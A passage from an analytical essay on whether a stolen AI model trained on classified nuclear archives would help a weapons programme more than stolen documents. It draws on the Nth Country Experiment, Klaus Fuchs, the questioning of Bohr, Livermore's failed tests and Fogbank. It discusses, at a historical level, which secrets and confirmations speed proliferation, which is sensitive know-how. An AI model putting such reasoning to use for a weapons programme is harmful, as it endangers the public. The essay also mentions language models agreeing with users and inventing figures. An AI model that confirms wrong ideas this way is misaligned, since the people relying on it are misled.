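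The argument from synthesis is that a model could be better than an imperfect copy of its documents, because training might combine clues from separate records. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) provides the best evidence. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance and direction between known cities and one identified only by a number. Afterwards the model could often say that the city was Paris, and could answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the statements again.

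In this experiment, training rewarded the connection. A model that infers that the unknown city is Paris can predict all 5,000 distances better, so every statement pushes the weights the same way. In the earlier supplier example, identifying the culprit would improve the prediction of only a few words in three documents. The experiment supports the idea that a model can synthesize information when an archive contains thousands of measurements with one hidden cause. It gives much less reason to expect a model to connect three scattered remarks, which is the kind of link that need-to-know rules hide best.

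GPT-3.5 did worse when it read up to 200 of the statements along with the question, without fine-tuning. That seems to favour a nuclear-trained model over an open-weight model reading stolen documents. However, GPT-3.5 wasn't allowed to reason step by step in that test, and it could take in only a little text at a time. Models in 2026 reason at length over long documents, so this advantage has probably shrunk a lot and may be gone.

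Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated patterns, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a related ability. Models trained to always choose the risky option could then describe themselves as risky, though nothing in the training had stated this. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models also learn more from sources that the rest of their training data supports than from sources it contradicts. This could help with an archive in which later reports overturn earlier ones, provided the later reports are in the training data.

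### Exact figures and common knowledge

A stolen document is a much more faithful record than a stolen model. The document gives exact figures with a source, while the model reproduces common content well and rare content badly, and attaches no source to either. Documents can also be wrong, sometimes on purpose, like the flawed plans the CIA prepared for Iran, but an expert can cross-check them.

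Small error rates also add up. Suppose a piece of work depends on 20 separate figures, and a model gives each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

At least one figure would be wrong nearly two times out of three, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer which. The 95% is invented, and it is generous given the results of the experiments on new facts.

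Beginners could tolerate such errors because they mostly need the general picture, which open textbooks also give. Engineers building something need exact values that are specific to one design and may appear in only a few documents. Model weights are least reliable for these values.

The strongest argument for the stolen model's value is still that it could reveal the laboratories' unpublished experience. The experiments suggest that a model would reproduce this experience well mainly where staff had repeatedly written down the same lesson over the decades. Only people with clearances could judge how much of the archive is that repetitive.

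## The Nth Country Experiment and design from open sources

In the 1960s, the Nth Country Experiment at the Livermore laboratory tested how far young physicists who knew almost nothing about nuclear weapons could get in designing one from open literature alone. It is the best public evidence of how much work a first design takes a programme that has stolen nothing, and therefore of how much work theft could save.

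The experiment's name reflects worry at the time about the spread of nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to call whichever state came next the "Nth country", and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that gets government records declassified, has published the main documents on the experiment.

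### Three physicists and a library

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the participants. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, working half-time. Robert Selden, on assignment from the US Army, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had earned their doctorates in 1964, in fields far from bomb design. Dobson had once seen a chain reaction demonstrated with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden recalled that all he had known about explosives was that TNT was the name of one.

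The physicists' task was to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant yield". The only guidance on that phrase was that a few such weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. The physicists could read anything unclassified. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes Selden as saying that the method was to go to the library, look under all the subjects and keep going. Senior Livermore staff stood in for the imaginary country's support teams. When the physicists needed an experiment or a large calculation, they wrote down exactly what they wanted, and the staff sent back a result.

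Two of the rules made the work much easier than in a real programme. The physicists did not have to work out how to obtain fissile material, and they were told to assume that any material could be made into any shape. However, an imaginary treasury department said the country could afford only one fissile material. The physicists chose plutonium and the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They believed they could have finished the simpler type much sooner.

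The physicists had a complete rough design by December 1965. They thought some further calculations were essential and expected them to take "a month or two". The work continued through most of 1966 and, in their view, brought them to a new level of understanding. They admitted that they would have submitted something like the earlier design if they had known how long the work would take.

The work took about three person-years in total. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that almost half of that time was spent on the final report and other documentation. In April 1967, Livermore's specialists carried out a hypothetical test of the device by calculating how it would have performed. The overseeing committee celebrated with a party for the physicists and a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

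### The verdict

James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the summary report, told officials at later briefings that it was unclassified that the experiment had used only open sources and had succeeded. Nearly everything else was secret. A State Department notice from the time also credited the physicists with a "workable" design. Dobson remembered Frank taking them aside after their last briefing to say that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

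Two other Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, were more critical. In a review that Frank included in the summary report, they found that the laboratory's detailed calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures. They couldn't trace the predictions back to the data supplied, and wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They also thought a real government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

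Both judgments can be right, since a device may work even if its designers had poor grounds for predicting how well. Readers of the censored text can't tell how large the disagreement was. The Department of Energy has also withheld the bibliography, the main conclusions and most of the design itself, so no outsider can check the verdict.

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), written before the 1969 report was public, the historian Alex Wellerstein found no evidence of success in the summary report and guessed that the device would have yielded a few kilotons at most. The 1969 report shows that Livermore did count the experiment as a success, but it doesn't address Wellerstein's main point, which is that the hardest part of designing a weapon since the Manhattan Project has been having confidence that it will work as expected. The United States and the Soviet Union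 got that confidence from a very large number of test explosions. The three physicists had only calculations and the opinion of people who had seen the tests.

The experiment also does not show that any three physicists could have done it. When asked whether they could, Frank suggested not. Livermore was selective, and the three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They could also use the laboratory's computers at a time when few countries had anything comparable.

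In other ways the rules held them back. They could not discuss their ideas with other specialists, and Frank regretted the lack of the "vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their work. A real programme would have had this feedback and could have changed the design as parts were made and tried.

### What stolen secrets would add to a first design

If good physicists can reach a credible first design from a library, neither stolen documents nor a stolen model can add much to that part of the work. The proliferation value of either depends on the best substitute, which in this case was publicly available literature.

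The summary report also shows how small a part of the work the design is. It estimates that plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build (roughly $600 million in today's money) and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. If the plants employed 300 people, one year of operation would take a hundred times as much labour as the whole design, which took the physicists three person-years. At a generous $50,000 per person-year in 1960s money, the design would have cost $150,000, or 0.25% of the cost of building the plants.

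That comparison somewhat understates the design work, because the three person-years cover only the physicists and not the support staff who ran experiments and calculations for them. The figure also omits nearly all the engineering, which the rules excluded from the task. The summary report assumes a separate complex of workshops and explosives plants, able to make five to ten weapons a year, whose cost would be additional to the $60 million. Weaponisation is therefore a much bigger job than the experiment suggests, and stolen records might help more with the parts the physicists never had to do.

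C. R. Henry, who prepared the cost estimate, expected plutonium production to limit the rate of weapon production, so that the weapon workshops would usually need only one shift a day. In such a programme, a stolen file that provided the design at the start might not lead to a first weapon any sooner. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, also calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation.

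A thief who already had fissile material would gain more from a stolen design. Three person-years is a year and a half of full-time work for two people, and a complete design might save much of that. A team weaker than Livermore's might save more time, but it would also find the design harder to understand.

Designing a weapon from open sources has also become easier since 1967. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who produced a bomb design on paper from public information in 1976. Wellerstein notes that critics objected to both Phillips's design and Livermore's on the ground that nobody had good reason to be confident in them. A programme starting in 2026 has far more published physics than Phillips had, as well as cheap computing and open-weight models to help it read the literature. These shorten the time it would need to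 produce a design without theft, and so lower the value of a stolen one.

### The value of confirmation

The physicists could communicate with the committee only in writing because, as Dobson and colleagues explain, Livermore wanted to avoid "such well known security leaks as raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The committee was also not allowed to volunteer information. Frank compared its members to a New Englander who says yes when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

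These precautions make sense because a guess becomes more useful once someone who knows the answer confirms it. A team with three plausible approaches may have to work on all three. If a weapons scientist winces at two of them, the team can drop those and put everyone on the third, even though the scientist has taught them no new physics. The scientist's reaction can also show the team that it has checked its work enough and should start building.

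Hiroshima was the first confirmation of this kind. Burr recounts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the bomb went off. Dobson thought the same twenty years later. In Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), Dobson says the big advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing "that it could work".

Smaller confirmations got through despite the rules. The physicists recorded every possible leak in an appendix to the summary report. One day in 1965 a department secretary hurried to collect the notices for a seminar because someone had sent them out before they were declassified. The physicists could have read everything in the notice elsewhere, but they learned from her hurry that its subject mattered to the laboratory. Another time Selden had some contact outside the laboratory, though censors have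 blacked out most of the account. He learned nothing new but came back more confident in the team's understanding, and Dobson wrote of being "much encouraged".

The lack of confirmation slowed them down. At one stage they skipped a request to save time, then spent considerably longer satisfying themselves that their estimates were good enough. They spent all of 1966 moving from a design they had to one they trusted, which accounts for about half of the three person-years. Some of that work would have been necessary anyway, but a reliable answer to "is this good enough?" might have saved them months.

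American rules treat confirming classified information as harmful even when the information is already public. The Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the technical accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is classified. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) lets staff collect public articles about nuclear weapons but forbids them to limit a collection to those that contain classified information, since that would show which articles are accurate. It also tells them not to say "no comment" selectively, because refusing one question and answering the next can reveal which one involved classified information.

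In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the writer Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government argued that the danger lay in certain concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, which supports the idea that synthesis has value. By suing, the government also signaled to readers that Morland had probably got something right.

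### Whether a stolen model could confirm a guess

A nuclear-trained model looks well suited to confirming guesses. Its holder could describe an idea and ask whether it would work, as often as they liked, without embarrassment and without anyone at the laboratory knowing. The Livermore physicists, by contrast, put off some requests early on and never made others, because they were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary" in front of senior staff.

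How much a "yes" is worth depends on how often the source says yes to wrong ideas as well as right ones. In odds, the rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a team thinks its idea has an even chance of being right. If an expert who approves 95% of right ideas and 5% of wrong ones approves it, the odds rise to 19 to 1, or 95%. If a model that approves 90% of right ideas and 45% of wrong ones approves it, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the team would still have to check almost everything. These figures are invented, but a high rate of false approval is a realistic worry because language models tend to agree with the person asking and can produce a fluent reason for nearly anything. Asking the same model ten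 times doesn't help much, since it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

Dobson wrote in the security appendix that none of the remarks the physicists overheard at Livermore would have been a possible leak if they had come from somebody known to be ignorant of weapon design. The remarks mattered because people at the laboratory knew the answers. This counts against the model more heavily, because a thief can't tell whether a given answer comes from a classified test report or from an enthusiast's website in the original training data. The thief could measure the model's accuracy on public questions, but it may do well on those and badly on facts that appear in a handful of secret reports.

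No published test seems to measure how reliably a model trained on secret facts confirms correct guesses about them. Public work on nuclear questions avoids anything close to such a test. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a filter for worrying nuclear conversations with NNSA's help. The agency gave the company a list of warning signs prepared in a shareable form, and checked whether the filter correctly labelled test conversations as harmful or benign.

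Stolen documents can confirm a guess more reliably than a stolen model can, but more slowly. A test report that describes the same approach and its result, with a date and names, is close to an expert's confirmation. Finding that report in a paper archive could take months. If the files are digital and readable, retrieval with an open-weight model removes most of that delay, so the documents can confirm any guess they address directly almost as quickly as the stolen model can.

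The trained model could be more useful than the documents when no page discusses the guess, such as a new combination of old ideas. It might then give something like an experienced designer's first impression, drawn from many cases. That could include doubt about a bad guess, which would be very useful if it were reliable. But such answers also go furthest beyond the training text, and the thief could check them only by doing the work.

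### Blueprints and understanding

Introducing the briefing in the summer of 1968, Frank recalled a belief, common after the Second World War, that a few pages could give another country the secret of the bomb. Frank acknowledged that a "purloined set of official blueprints" might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer and at least as important to success. The National Security Archive interprets this as a reference to tacit knowledge.

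One advantage of a chatbot over a blueprint is that someone who doesn't see why a drawing specifies a certain part can ask, and ask again if the first answer is unclear. It is hard to say how much this would have helped the Livermore physicists. They gained much of their understanding by doing the calculations, and even by writing the final report, which they said had clarified their ideas. Reading a good explanation is a poor replacement for that work. A model might have been more useful for criticizing their ideas, as a colleague they were not allowed to have would have done, though an ordinary open-weight model can now do this too, at least on the published physics.

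The physicists told their audiences that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem. A newcomer with a stolen archive or a stolen model faces the same difficulty.

Somebody at the briefings also asked Dobson and Selden what information they would now tell their spies to steal. The Department of Energy has withheld their answer, which would be the most direct evidence available on the value of stolen nuclear secrets because the two had just designed a weapon without any.

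### Where open sources ran out

The physicists thought their fission design was credible without a test. They did not think this was possible for thermonuclear weapons, which get much of their energy from fusion and can be far more powerful: "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". They added that further study might change their minds, since they had felt much the same about fission at the start.

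Their doubt suggests that secrets are worth more to a programme that wants to go beyond a first bomb. Without them, its best option would be to run its own tests, which are expensive and hard to hide, so stolen records of other people's tests might spare it much more than a stolen first design would. This applies to both documents and a model, but test records consist largely of exact measurements, which documents preserve better.

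## Klaus Fuchs's papers in Moscow and Fuchs in Britain

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain, joined the bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. After the war he returned to Britain and worked on the British bomb. The Soviet Union therefore had Fuchs's documents, while Britain had Fuchs himself and several other Los Alamos veterans. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis uses the two countries to examine how weapon knowledge spreads. They are the nearest thing to a natural experiment comparing documents with experienced people, though a rather messy one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and Britain in October 1952.

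### What Moscow received

The first important document to reach Moscow, the report of Britain's MAUD committee, came from a spy other than Fuchs. The committee's physicists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was possible within a few years. Their report reached Moscow that October, but nobody acted on it for about a year. The historian David Holloway gives two reasons in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the information from the London spies was so good that it might be a trap.

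In September 1942 Stalin approved a small research project. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen to lead it, read the MAUD report that autumn and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

Fuchs's material from Los Alamos was more specific. He reported how plutonium behaved, which Soviet physicists couldn't measure because they had no samples, and he described the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945 and used on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb followed that design. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

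Moscow also sent questions back. On 10 April 1945 it told its representative in New York that information from "Charles", Fuchs's code name, was "of great value", and listed further points it wanted to establish (Dombey 2010, *A review of Atomic*). The Soviet Union therefore had some access to Fuchs himself as well as his papers, but all questions and answers had to pass through intelligence officers and couriers.

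### How Soviet scientists used the papers

Kurchatov reviewed the intelligence himself. He wrote that some conclusions looked "dubious" to him and others "poorly substantiated", according to an article on the website Libmonster. He was surprised that Western physicists had preferred one method of enriching uranium to another. In March 1943 he noticed a few passing remarks suggesting that a reactor might produce a second material for bombs, and went to the American journal *Physical Review* to see what physicists had published on the subject before the war ended open publication. He could combine the stolen hints with the open literature because he knew which remarks mattered.

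How quickly the Soviet programme could use the stolen documents also depended on how fast Kurchatov could read them. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reproduces a letter of September 1944 in which he told Beria that he had spent a month on a preliminary study of 3,000 new pages. A modern programme could search that many pages in an afternoon with an open-weight model. But faster reading would not have supplied the programme with uranium, and in the same letter Kurchatov called the state of Soviet work "completely unsatisfactory", above all in raw materials and uranium enrichment.

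Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book of the same name, describes how he instead proposed promising lines of research and dropped ideas into meetings and seminars, which other physicists then investigated independently. Many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. Kurchatov gained a great reputation for scientific intuition, based partly on information from the spies.

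The secrecy also helped to check the stolen information, because a team that reaches the same answer without having seen it provides good evidence that the answer is right. But the team has to repeat much of the work, so the intelligence saves effort mainly by showing which work is worth doing. Kurchatov described the benefit in much the same way, writing that the intelligence had provided "very important guidelines for our research" and let his scientists bypass many laborious stages.

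Kovalchuk and colleagues go further and call the intelligence useless without the calculations of Soviet physicists. They work at the institute named after Kurchatov, so one would expect them to favour the physicists, but their basic point seems right. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had published on nuclear chain reactions before the war, and Soviet scientists could check most of what the spies sent. An organisation's ability to understand and use outside knowledge is called absorptive capacity. A country without such scientists would have gained less from the same 3,000 pages.

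### Questions for Niels Bohr

In November 1945 Beria sought to have Niels Bohr questioned in person. Bohr, a Danish physicist known to favour the open exchange of scientific results, had advised the bomb's designers at Los Alamos and then returned to Copenhagen. *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (1945) reports that Beria sent a small group to Denmark on the pretext of looking for laboratory equipment stolen by the Germans. One member, the physicist Yakov Terletsky, met Bohr on 14 and 16 November with questions that Kurchatov and other scientists had prepared in Moscow. Bohr answered 22 of the questions, according to the Wilson Center's *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945).

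Terletsky was a poor choice for getting answers. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *What Bohr told Beria* that Terletsky specialized in another branch of physics and had spent less than a week learning the basics of nuclear technology. Beria wanted a novice because an expert's questions might have shown Bohr how much the Soviet Union already knew. But an expert could also have pressed Bohr harder. When Terletsky asked for certain physical constants, Bohr gave only a lower limit. When Terletsky asked for exact numbers, Bohr said they didn't matter, although they did, and Wellerstein has no doubt that Bohr knew them.

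People still disagree about what the Soviet Union gained from questioning Bohr. Kurchatov (1945), in *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning*, wrote that Bohr had given definite answers about the main directions of the work and that one of his remarks deserved theoretical study. The intelligence officer Pavel Sudoplatov made far larger claims in his 1994 memoir, *Special Tasks*. According to Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow*, Sudoplatov said that Bohr had explained what was wrong with a Soviet reactor and how to fix it. Bohr's son Aage, who was in the room, denied that his father gave away any secrets, and according to scholars who read Terletsky's account, Terletsky called the meeting a failure.

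Sudoplatov's story also has a problem with dates. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, more than a year after Terletsky's visit.

Some accounts cite Kurchatov's approval as evidence that the interview with Bohr was useful. A letter in The New York Review of Books drew on the Russian archives to argue that Kurchatov had found the material valuable, and *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* credits the interview with supplying "the missing information" for the bomb. But Kurchatov's evaluation is only three short paragraphs long. He divided the questions into general ones and ones about physical data, praised the answers to the general ones, and did not assess the data. Wellerstein compared several of the answers with the Smyth Report, the US government's official history of the bomb project, published in August 1945, and found almost nothing new. He guesses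 that Kurchatov was positive because he wanted to keep Beria happy with everyone involved. The Federation of American Scientists also concluded that Bohr had provided little more than the Smyth Report.

The sceptics have the better case, since Bohr's answers survive and anyone can compare them with the published report. Kurchatov may still have gained a little, because Soviet officials had reason to distrust an official American history and Bohr's answers helped confirm it.

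With a stolen nuclear-trained model, Kurchatov could have asked all 22 questions himself in a few minutes and followed up every vague reply. He would have needed no cover story, and nobody abroad would have learned from the questions what he didn't know. These are advantages over both Fuchs's couriers and Terletsky's visit. But knowing whether to believe the answers would have been harder than getting them. Bohr wrongly dismissed the idea of a much more powerful "super-bomb" as unreal, and Wellerstein still can't tell whether Bohr was misinformed or misleading Terletsky. A model would have had no motive to mislead, but it might well have given a made-up number where Bohr declined to give one.

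### How much time the papers saved

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet project fall between one and two years. In November 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs's spying, as the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* shows. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said "maybe one or two years at most" for the spies' help in general, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Kovalchuk and colleagues put the time saved at about a year. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

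Holloway's book allows for a somewhat larger effect. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he thinks the stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union months or even years, and that on the best estimates it could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952. If the date was 1952, the secrets saved more than two years.

These people had different reasons to overstate or understate the value of the intelligence. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind the bomb, which angered the scientists enough that they published secret records of their own work. The scientists admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, but said it had left them many questions to solve. Flerov had strong reason to play down the spies, so it is somewhat reassuring that he gave the same range as Dean. All the figures are still estimates, because nobody can rerun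 the programme without Fuchs.

In the notation used earlier, $T_{\text{with}}$ was about four years, from August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb a top priority, to the test. If $V$ was between one and two years, then

$$\frac{V}{T_{\text{without}}} = \frac{1}{5} \text{ to } \frac{2}{6},$$

so espionage shortened the programme by between a fifth and a third. That is a lot for one of the most successful thefts in history to save, but the Soviet Union still had to do most of the work.

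The figure leaves out the early reports' role in starting the project. Högselius and Klüppelberg argue in *Bomb Geographies* that secret reports of British and American work led the Kremlin to take its own nuclear scientists seriously. But the wartime project stayed small. Holloway says that in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were asking for about 400 more people, and that the bombing of Hiroshima, a public event, turned the project into a crash programme.

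### Uranium and factories

Kurchatov had about 20 kilograms of uranium when his laboratory opened in 1943. In August 1945 the Soviet government still didn't know where it would get enough for a bomb. Holloway considers this the great difference between the Soviet project and the Manhattan Project, which had access to ore from the Belgian Congo. The Soviet Union didn't find its main early supply until 1946, in the part of Germany it occupied.

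In 1945 Khariton and a colleague went to Germany and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said the find had saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. That didn't necessarily bring the bomb forward by a year, but the uranium may have been worth nearly as much as everything the spies sent.

In January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and not to worry about cost. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project in some way. About half searched for or mined uranium, and over 200,000 worked in construction. The weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium works together employed about 100,000. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, counts hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and factories, and several new industries.

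Kurchatov at first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. Problems at the first plutonium-producing reactor closed it for a year. The enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if they had produced it sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have used the simpler uranium design instead of the plutonium design that Fuchs had described.

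This is good evidence that the supply of material limited the speed of the Soviet program. Even a perfect set of plans in 1946 could not have produced a test that year, because there was no plutonium for the bomb. The spies also sent information on enrichment and plutonium, so some of the year or two they saved probably came from faster work on the material, which was the slowest part of the program. A thief in a similar position today would want records of how to make the material at least as much as weapon designs, whether in documents or in a model's weights.

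### Fuchs in Britain

Frank Close, a physicist and Fuchs's biographer, thinks that by 1946 nobody in Britain knew more than Fuchs about building an atomic bomb, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon* (2019). Fuchs headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the new British atomic research centre, and continued to work on the bomb there. William Penney, who led the British weapon team, had also been at Los Alamos. Both men had seen the work done and, unlike documents, could answer each other's questions.

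But Britain had few of the other things it needed. It had no plutonium industry, and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut it off from American information, although British scientists had helped to build the American bomb. In January 1947 the government decided to make a bomb, but the first reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, started up only in October 1950. Britain did not have usable plutonium until 1952, months before the test.

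The British also chose not to make an exact copy. Dennis writes that they worried about how to assemble the American weapon safely in flight, and ended up with a slightly different design. The changes required new engineering that no Los Alamos veteran could supply from memory. Dennis concludes that in both countries tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew". Soviet engineers had to work out the practices behind the drawings for themselves, and British engineers had to build up a workforce that had never done the job, even though they had a few people to guide it.

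Britain then lost Fuchs when the police arrested him in February 1950, a little over halfway between the decision and the test.

### Paper against people

Britain took about five years and nine months from its decision to build a bomb to its first test. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's crash order to its first test. Taken at face value, these figures show that the Soviet Union, which had Fuchs's papers, was about 21 months faster than Britain, which had Fuchs himself.

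The two countries' resources differed too much for this comparison to show that papers are better than people. Stalin gave the bomb first claim on the resources of a huge state and used prisoners from the labour camps. Britain was short of money and materials, which it also needed for housing and exports. Because both countries had to wait for plutonium, any help that Fuchs gave with the weapon itself may have had little effect on the date of the British test.

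Comparing the Soviet Union with Britain doesn't fully separate the value of Fuchs's papers from the value of having experts, because the Soviet Union had access to both. It could put questions to Fuchs, who was still sending it secrets in 1948 while he worked for Britain. About 200 German specialists also worked on parts of the Soviet project, bringing some of the practical skill that Fuchs's papers lacked. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was so important to making uranium metal for the reactors that he became a Hero of Socialist Labour.

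The case supports the narrower conclusions that papers can save a strong programme a year or so, even when its scientists have to check them, and that people with direct experience can't make up for missing factories. But the dates of two tests can't show how much the same programme would have gained from Fuchs instead of his papers, so they can't show what a model that answered a little like Fuchs would add to a stolen archive.

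A closer comparison is between two groups of Soviet scientists, only one of which had access to stolen information. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Holloway says the government set up two groups to study such a weapon. Zeldovich's group received the intelligence, but Igor Tamm's did not. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, came up with a different design. The Soviet Union tested his design first, in August 1953.

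The American ideas of 1946 had been wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that Fuchs could have given the Soviet Union only "erroneous assumptions and incomplete calculations", because the Americans had not yet found a workable design. Two groups are too few to prove much, and Tamm's included exceptional people. Still, Zeldovich's group had authentic secret papers from the world's leading weapons laboratory and was misled by them. A model trained on the same papers would have learned the same mistake. Records that continued into the 1950s would have included the correction, so a thief would need to know when a model's training records ended. That is easy to see in a dated archive but hard to establish from weights.

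## Livermore's failed first tests and the loss of Fogbank

Shortages of uranium and factories slowed the Soviet and British programmes, but so did gaps in knowledge, and nobody can fully separate the two causes. The effect of missing knowledge is easier to see in two American failures. Livermore's designers had Los Alamos's secrets, ample money and fissile material, but their first two weapon tests fizzled in 1953. Half a century later, American engineers struggled to remake a classified material called Fogbank, even though they were working from the government's own records.

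### Livermore's first tests

Livermore opened in September 1952 and soon became the country's second weapons laboratory. Its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, according to Dennis. On 31 March 1953 they fired their first device from the top of a 90-metre tower, and more than half of the tower was left standing (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2002). Staff tried to pull down the rest with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos captured the scene before they succeeded, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Another device failed on 11 April. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, a year later, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and none of its tests succeeded until March 1955.

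Dennis rightly concludes that Livermore's designers lacked the tacit knowledge that comes from having built a weapon. But they had also chosen a task for which Los Alamos's records were a poor guide, since records of tested designs give limited help with an untried one. They decided not to copy Los Alamos, and both devices that failed in 1953 had novel designs, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says reflected its commitment to be a "new ideas" laboratory. Livermore also wasn't cut off from experienced people, since its original job was to build instruments for tests in close collaboration with Los Alamos.

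Other countries' records also suggest that Livermore's ambition was much of the problem. MacKenzie concedes that foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have worked, even in China, where apparently nobody on the project had worked directly on a Soviet or Western weapon design. He counts this as evidence against the view that weapon design depends heavily on local experience. Those programmes also had years to prepare while they produced their fissile material, whereas Livermore fired its first device within seven months of opening. Livermore could risk failure because the United States had more material and would pay for more tests. A country with enough material for one bomb would have to be far more cautious.

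A thief therefore has more reason to copy a tested design than to invent one, and dated test reports are better suited to copying than a model is. A model might blend several tested designs into one that nobody has tested, without making this clear. Its user would then have an untested design, as Livermore did in 1953, but would believe it was proven.

Livermore learned from its failures. In 1957 it received the job of designing the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, and the first armed Polaris submarine went to sea in 1960, ahead of the most optimistic schedule. The lack of experience set the laboratory back a few years and caused some embarrassment.

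### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is a material used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government stopped making Fogbank in the early 1990s and dismantled the factory, then decided in 2000 that it needed more to refurbish the warheads. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

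Los Alamos published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes its statement that "most personnel involved with the original production process were no longer available". Staff therefore reconstructed the process from historical records, but the results were not good enough. Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, a column warning programmers about lost know-how, says the engineers struggled for months to find out why. They eventually traced the problem to a feature of the original production whose importance nobody had recorded.

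According to Desmond, the original staff had no reason to record this requirement because they had met it without trying. Some knowledge of how to make Fogbank did leave with the retiring workforce, as the usual account says, but no one seems ever to have known about this requirement. An interviewer could have questioned every retired worker without learning of it, though the same workers might have succeeded by repeating the old process, without knowing why.

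GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute material and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby. The first refurbished warhead slipped by a year, from September 2007 to September 2008. The overrun was about 2% of the estimated cost of the whole W76 refurbishment, then about $3.1 billion, and fixing production accounted for less than 1%. These figures exclude the new factory, which NNSA would have had to build anyway.

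Lost knowledge explains only part of the delay, which GAO blamed mainly on poor management. The factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and GAO noted that the warheads were delayed by almost exactly as long. NNSA had also cut short its trials at a small pilot plant to pay for other weapons. It dropped the idea of using a substitute in 2000 because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

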